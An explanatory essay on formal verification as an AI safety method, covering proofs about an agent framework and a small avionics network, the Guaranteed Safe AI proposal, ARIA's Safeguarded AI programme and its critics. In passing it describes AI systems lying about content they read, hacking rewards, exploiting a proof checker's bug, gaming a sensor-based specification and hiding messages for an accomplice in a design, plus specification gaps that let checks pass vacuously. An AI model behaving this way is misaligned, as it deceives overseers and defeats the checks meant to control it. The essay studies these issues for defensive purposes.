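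The agent framework does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation. An agent could read only permitted files and then lie about their contents, and every step would comply. Moon and Varshney accept this and recommend other methods for these problems.

They also point out that the theorem is about a description of the framework, not the Python program that runs. Dafny translates the verified code into Python, and they assume, without proving it, that the translation is correct. The description leaves out timing, hardware and what happens when several processes run at once. To check the result, they ran the Python program on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. It recorded only permitted events, though the test can't rule out failures in cases they didn't try.

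Interest in this kind of work is growing, though security experts do not consider it the most urgent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance, while frameworks for managing AI agents' permissions ranked third. A proof like the one for PocketFlow must start from such permissions.

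### A specification that left something unchecked

A proof can succeed merely because its specification is trivial. Moon and Varshney took several precautions against this. The language model that wrote the safety property normally could not see the framework's code, so it could not just describe what the code already did. They also damaged each proof in two ways, once by removing most of its content and once by adding a plausible mistake. If Dafny still accepted a damaged version, they rejected the specification as too weak.

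One specification for a document-lookup agent passed all of these checks but left out an important rule, that the agent may read only documents on an approved list. The template for specifications had a place to record tool calls but none for documents. In a comparison run where the language model could see the code, it left the record of tool calls empty because documents were not tool calls. The specification required every recorded tool call to be on the permitted list, which is true of an empty record.

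When the language model could not see the code, it recorded each document as if it were a tool call. In that case, the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read, although under a misleading name.

The damaged proofs did not reveal the problem because the damage affected other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each record can contain something. This would catch an empty record, but not a rule that nobody thought of. If the template had no place for sent emails and nobody noticed, the proof could succeed without restricting emails. A specification can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a list of penalties.

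### The two trusted bases

Moon and Varshney list most of their trusted base explicitly. For ACAS Xu, one can work it out from the method.

| What one has to trust | ACAS Xu networks | PocketFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The ten properties and their numerical limits | The policy on files, tools and steps |
| Description of the system | The network as a formula over exact real numbers | The description of the framework, and the rules for matching its states and events |
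| Proof software | Reluplex and the linear solver inside it, both with rounding | The Dafny verifier |
| Link to the running system | The aircraft uses the same parameters, and rounding does not change the advice | The Dafny compiler, the code that passes on the AI's actions, Python, the operating system and the hardware |
| Surroundings | The sensors are accurate, and the system selects the right network | Every outside effect passes through the interface |
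| What one does not have to trust | The training data and the training method | The AI model, its training and its prompts |

Neither proof depends on the training objective, so the PocketFlow proof would hold even for a model that hacked its rewards.

Moon and Varshney claim that no method that acts on the AI itself can give a universal guarantee. The ACAS Xu proofs are a counterexample for small networks, because they establish how the network itself behaves for every input in a region. The claim is true of current methods for language models, so developers who want a proof can get one only about the surrounding software, unless they find a way to prove something about the whole system.

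Some assumptions in the table are easier to remove than others. Better arithmetic can deal with rounding, and a separate checker can replace trust in a large solver. But sensor accuracy depends on the physical world, and effect exclusivity depends on everything else on the computer, so engineers have to support both assumptions with inspection and testing.

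## The proposal to prove whole AI systems safe

The ACAS Xu proofs show what advice a small network gives, and containment verification shows which actions an agent framework allows. They don't show what then happens to the aircraft or to other people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world.

The proposed design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can check. The AI proposes an action, a plan or a piece of software, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. Nobody has to understand the AI itself or know how its developers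 trained it.

The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π and world model m. This number could be the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates it, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range.

### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

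| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
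| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with learned components for some concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
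| 7 | – | Everything people might want | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above, whereas automated red-teaming reaches only level 4 or 5. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

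Proponents of such proofs argue that testing alone is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is, for cryptographic reasons, extremely hard to find without knowing the trigger. Powerful AI may also change the world so much that the tests no longer resemble the conditions in which it is used.

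Proponents compare the proposal to bridge engineering. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better civil engineering theory cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a chatbot's advice affects its users.

### A tank that must not overflow

In an invented example, an AI system proposes a controller for a water tank. The specification is that the probability of an overflow in the next 24 hours must be at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The world model makes four assumptions:

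- The tank holds 100 litres and starts with at most 80.
- An open inlet valve adds at most 5 litres a minute.
- Households may draw any amount of water at any time.
- When the controller orders the valve to close, the valve stays open for that minute with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whatever happened earlier.

Once a minute, the controller reads the exact level and orders the valve to close if the tank contains more than 80 litres. From 80 litres or less, the level can rise to at most 85 in one minute. Above 80, it can rise only if the valve fails, and then by at most 5 litres. After F failures, the level is therefore at most

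85 + 5F

litres, and an overflow takes at least four failures. The probability that the valve fails in four particular minutes is at most (1/10,000)⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶. A day has 1,440 minutes, which gives about 1.78 × 10¹¹ ways to choose four of them. Multiplying the two numbers gives an upper bound of about 0.000018 on the probability of an overflow.

| Controller closes the valve above | Failures needed for an overflow | Bound on the probability of an overflow in a day | Verifier's decision |
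|---|---|---|---|
| 80 litres | 4 | 0.0018% | Approve |
| 85 litres | 3 | 0.05% | Reject |
| 90 litres | 2 | 1% | Reject |

The proof covers the worst case, in which nobody draws any water, so it needs no probabilities for water use. The world model and specification are at about level 3, and the verifier is at level 10.

### Bounds instead of certainty

The tank's guarantee is probabilistic, since the controller may cause an overflow but is very unlikely to. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the main written critique of the proposal, claims that the proposal's advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is to bound the risk.

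If a verifier cannot prove a bound, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate that converges on the right answer with more computation. Such an estimate may still be too low when the computation stops. For the tank, one could simulate many days and count overflows. By the rule of three, about 170,000 simulated days without an overflow would support the figure of 0.0018% with 95% confidence. That result would apply only to the pattern of water use in the simulation, whereas the proof covers every pattern.

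Probabilistic guarantees can also allow for doubt about the world model. Suppose engineers are 99% sure of the valve's failure rate but think there is a 1% chance that it is ten times as high. At the higher rate, the same calculation gives a bound of 18%. Weighting the two bounds by their probabilities gives about 0.18%, a hundred times the original figure, so the verifier would reject the controller. If the engineers cannot say how likely the higher rate is (what economists call Knightian uncertainty), the cautious choice is to use 18%.

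### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop such guarantees. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple directed it at first, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, has since taken over. Ammann explains in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

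ARIA has changed this plan considerably. It stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning and moved the £18 million for this work to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write mathematical models and proofs. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

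ARIA then turned to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

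Neither Ammann's thesis nor ARIA's page reports a finished system with a numerical bound on harm. One funded team has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The strongest demonstration that Ammann cites comes from an older programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

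Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, called the proposal "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and asked for a demonstration. The programme still has more than a year to produce one. But verifying a firewall means proving properties of software, so even complete success would leave guarantees about effects in the physical world, the most ambitious part of the proposal, largely untested.

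### When the world model is wrong

A proof relative to a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank's model has a 1 in a million chance of being wrong in any minute. Over 1,440 minutes, the chance that it is wrong at least once is about 0.14%. Adding the 0.0018% from valve failures gives a bound almost 15 times the permitted 0.01%. To meet the specification, the chance of a model error would have to be below about 1 in 18 million per minute. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 100 years of observation without a discrepancy. The proof makes the controller easy to trust, but engineers still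 have to estimate statistically how reliable the valve, the pipes and the sensor are. They can reduce that uncertainty with physics and inspection, and many errors in the model would not cause an overflow.

Dickson argues that such problems are overwhelming for the most serious AI risks. Engineers proved that the Mars rover Perseverance's landing software was free of certain internal faults. Yet about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Biology is harder still. He thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body, starting from detailed measurements of a real one. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

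Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still safe to rely on if it covers everything that might really happen. The tank's model does this for water use. For a virus, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it could not infect anyone, and one would not need to predict the course of an illness. The check would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

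This is a far smaller calculation than simulating a body, so Dickson's estimate of the difficulty is too pessimistic for this case. But it doesn't cover another danger he mentions, someone inserting harmful DNA directly into human cells. Each route to harm needs its own model, and a guarantee against harm in general needs a reason to think the list of routes is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give two general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, although Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that making them explicit only moves the problem, and that people could examine the threats directly instead. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out plans complicated enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models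 must be possible. But a plan needs only the facts that make it work, while a safety guarantee has to account for every harmful side effect. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people cannot audit.

They also recommend monitoring the system in use. If the tank gains 7 litres in a minute, the world model is wrong, and a monitor can switch to a simpler backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. If the guarantee is conditional, monitoring can check whether the conditions still hold, but it helps only if the monitor detects the error early enough for the backup to work.

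Guarantees that cover a short time can be easier to prove. In a setup Ammann describes, an untrusted controller may continue only while a backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. If a backup brings the tank down to 80 litres every hour, the bound on the risk from valve failures falls from about 1 in 56,000 per day to about 1 in 850 million. The allowance for errors in the model does not change.

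Dickson's last objection is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a faulty transistor or a hidden backdoor, and a chatbot's user cannot inspect the computer running it. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, together with hardware that reveals tampering. People would then have to trust the hardware, so some physical inspection would probably still be necessary.

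### Harm that is hard to define

"The chatbot must not give harmful advice" is harder to state mathematically than "the tank must not overflow." Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user, and people disagree about borderline cases. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and choose a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action then causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and another action would have led to a better outcome.

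Suppose a treatment leaves a patient with a utility of 0.4 when another would have led to 0.6. If the default is 0.5, the doctor has caused harm, but if it is 0.3, the doctor has not. What counts as harm under the definition therefore depends on the default and utilities someone chooses, and these are the choices people argue about.

Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. It suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but point to the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of the ChatGPT example, because although the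 tests did miss failures, the proposal offers no proof that would have prevented them.

Even in a narrow application, a powerful AI might hide instructions for an accomplice in the details of a design that meets its specification. Ammann proposes proving that the design is the only correct solution to the task. The AI can then only supply it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so in practice designers might have to settle for limiting how much information the AI can convey by choosing among them.

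### Lists of forbidden outcomes

Like a list of penalties, a specification written as a list of forbidden outcomes can leave out harms that its designers didn't foresee. The tank's specification allows a controller that never opens the valve and leaves the households without water. If the designers also forbid an empty tank, a controller can still wear out the valve by moving it every minute. The verifier approves any controller that avoids the listed outcomes, so an AI searching for the approved controller that uses the fewest resources may choose one that does unlisted harm.

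The wording of each item can also be wrong. If the specification limits the sensor's reading instead of the amount of water, a controller can comply by making the sensor read low. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system optimises strongly.

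A proved limit still has advantages over a penalty. Like other constraints, it doesn't let the system trade extra risk for task reward. It also covers every route to an overflow that the world model contains, including routes the designers never imagined, whereas a penalty for leaving the valve open would miss a blocked drain. Dalrymple and colleagues also require specifications to have a ceiling, so that a system that fully satisfies one gains nothing by pushing further in the same direction.

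Designers can also specify what is allowed. Ammann expects many specifications to list the conditions a system may enter, such as a water level between 20 and 85 litres. This excludes every level outside that range, including those the designers did not foresee, but it does not protect the water's purity if the model has no variable for purity.

The proponents' main answer is that people can inspect a specification. Regulators and the public can read a limit such as "at most 1 in 10,000 per day" and object to it, and AI systems can look for cases where the rules permit something bad. A published list of penalties is just as readable, but readers cannot easily work out what behaviour the coefficients will produce. With a proved specification, they at least know that the listed requirements hold in the model.

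Designers who are unsure of the right specification can require the system to satisfy several. Suppose they don't know whether water damages the wall above 100 litres or above 95. The controller that closes the valve above 80 litres meets the first limit, but three failures are enough to take it past 95, which raises the bound to 0.05%. A controller that closes the valve above 75 litres meets both. This approach works if at least one of the specifications is adequate. If they all omit the same harm, satisfying them doesn't prevent it, and if there are too many, the verifier may reject every useful controller.

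### Large models and AI-written proofs

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Lummis (2026) notes in *GSAI Seminar May 2026* that people often dismiss formal verification as unscalable for frontier AI. Ammann largely agrees about the models themselves, but replies that the proposal doesn't require proofs about them. An enormous model could design the tank's controller, and the verifier would only have to check the controller's one-line rule. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well.

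This answer works if the AI's useful output is small enough to check. The original difficulty remains if the output is itself a large neural network, or if the AI has to respond to people continuously. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at many tasks, so developers would still need other ways to make those uses safe.

Proofs have also been expensive because experts had to write them. Ammann's thesis predicts that AI will change this, because an untrusted AI can search for a proof and a small, trusted program can check it. The AI may also supply a certificate, an object that is hard to find but easy to check. The formula 85 + 5F is a simple example, because once someone suggests it, a reader can confirm that each minute preserves it. Researchers now train neural networks to act as certificates for systems too complicated for handwritten ones.

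Some evidence for this view came in 2026 from the PocketFlow proofs, which language models wrote. However, PocketFlow is very small. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, also points out that the most impressive AI-written proofs are of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques do not apply directly to software.

Even if proofs become easier to produce, the design also needs a world model and a specification. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving but sees much less evidence that it can build accurate models of the world or write good specifications. Ammann replies that AI assistants can draft models and suggest counterexamples while people audit the results. She expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so the amount that people can carefully audit may become the new limit.

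Proof checkers also give AI systems less room for reward hacking than tests do, because a proof has to cover every case, but the checker itself could have a bug. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether an AI model's proof will exploit a flaw in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Both bettors agree that this would be a serious case of misalignment and that Lean was not designed to keep out malicious agents.

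### What the incompleteness theorem rules out

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

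Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must follow as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and all sufficiently large n, the formal system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

To prove this, suppose a formal system could prove such a statement for n equal to one million. A program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one of such a statement, then print the x in it. This program would need only the rules of the formal system and the number n, which might take 10,000 bits. The complexity of x would then be at most 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof that it is over a million.

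The contradiction comes entirely from the claim that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal systems cannot prove such claims above a certain threshold of complexity, and adding "x complies" to the claim does not change this. A safety verifier only has to prove that x complies, so it never has to prove that x is complex.

Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity, which does not follow. Suppose a string complies whenever its first bit is 0, so that half of all strings comply. This satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant instances are plentiful, and most of these strings are about as complex as strings of their length can be. Yet a verifier can certify every compliant string by reading one bit. Similarly, a record of the tank's level may be long and irregular, but anyone can check that the level never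 exceeds 100 litres.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each instance instead. The theorem leaves this possible, but it leaves ordinary verification possible for the same reason.

For some properties, no fixed, sound verifier can certify every safe instance, but for a different reason. A program that works through all proofs can list every instance that a verifier is able to certify, so if no program can list all the safe instances, the verifier must miss some. One example is Nayebi's question of whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, although proofs about particular agents remain possible.

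A gatekeeper can reject whatever it cannot prove safe, even if that means rejecting some safe systems. This makes it less useful but not less safe, as long as rejection is harmless. But rejecting a self-driving car's next manoeuvre on the motorway could cause a crash, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring such a system to a safe state. The backup would need its own safety argument.
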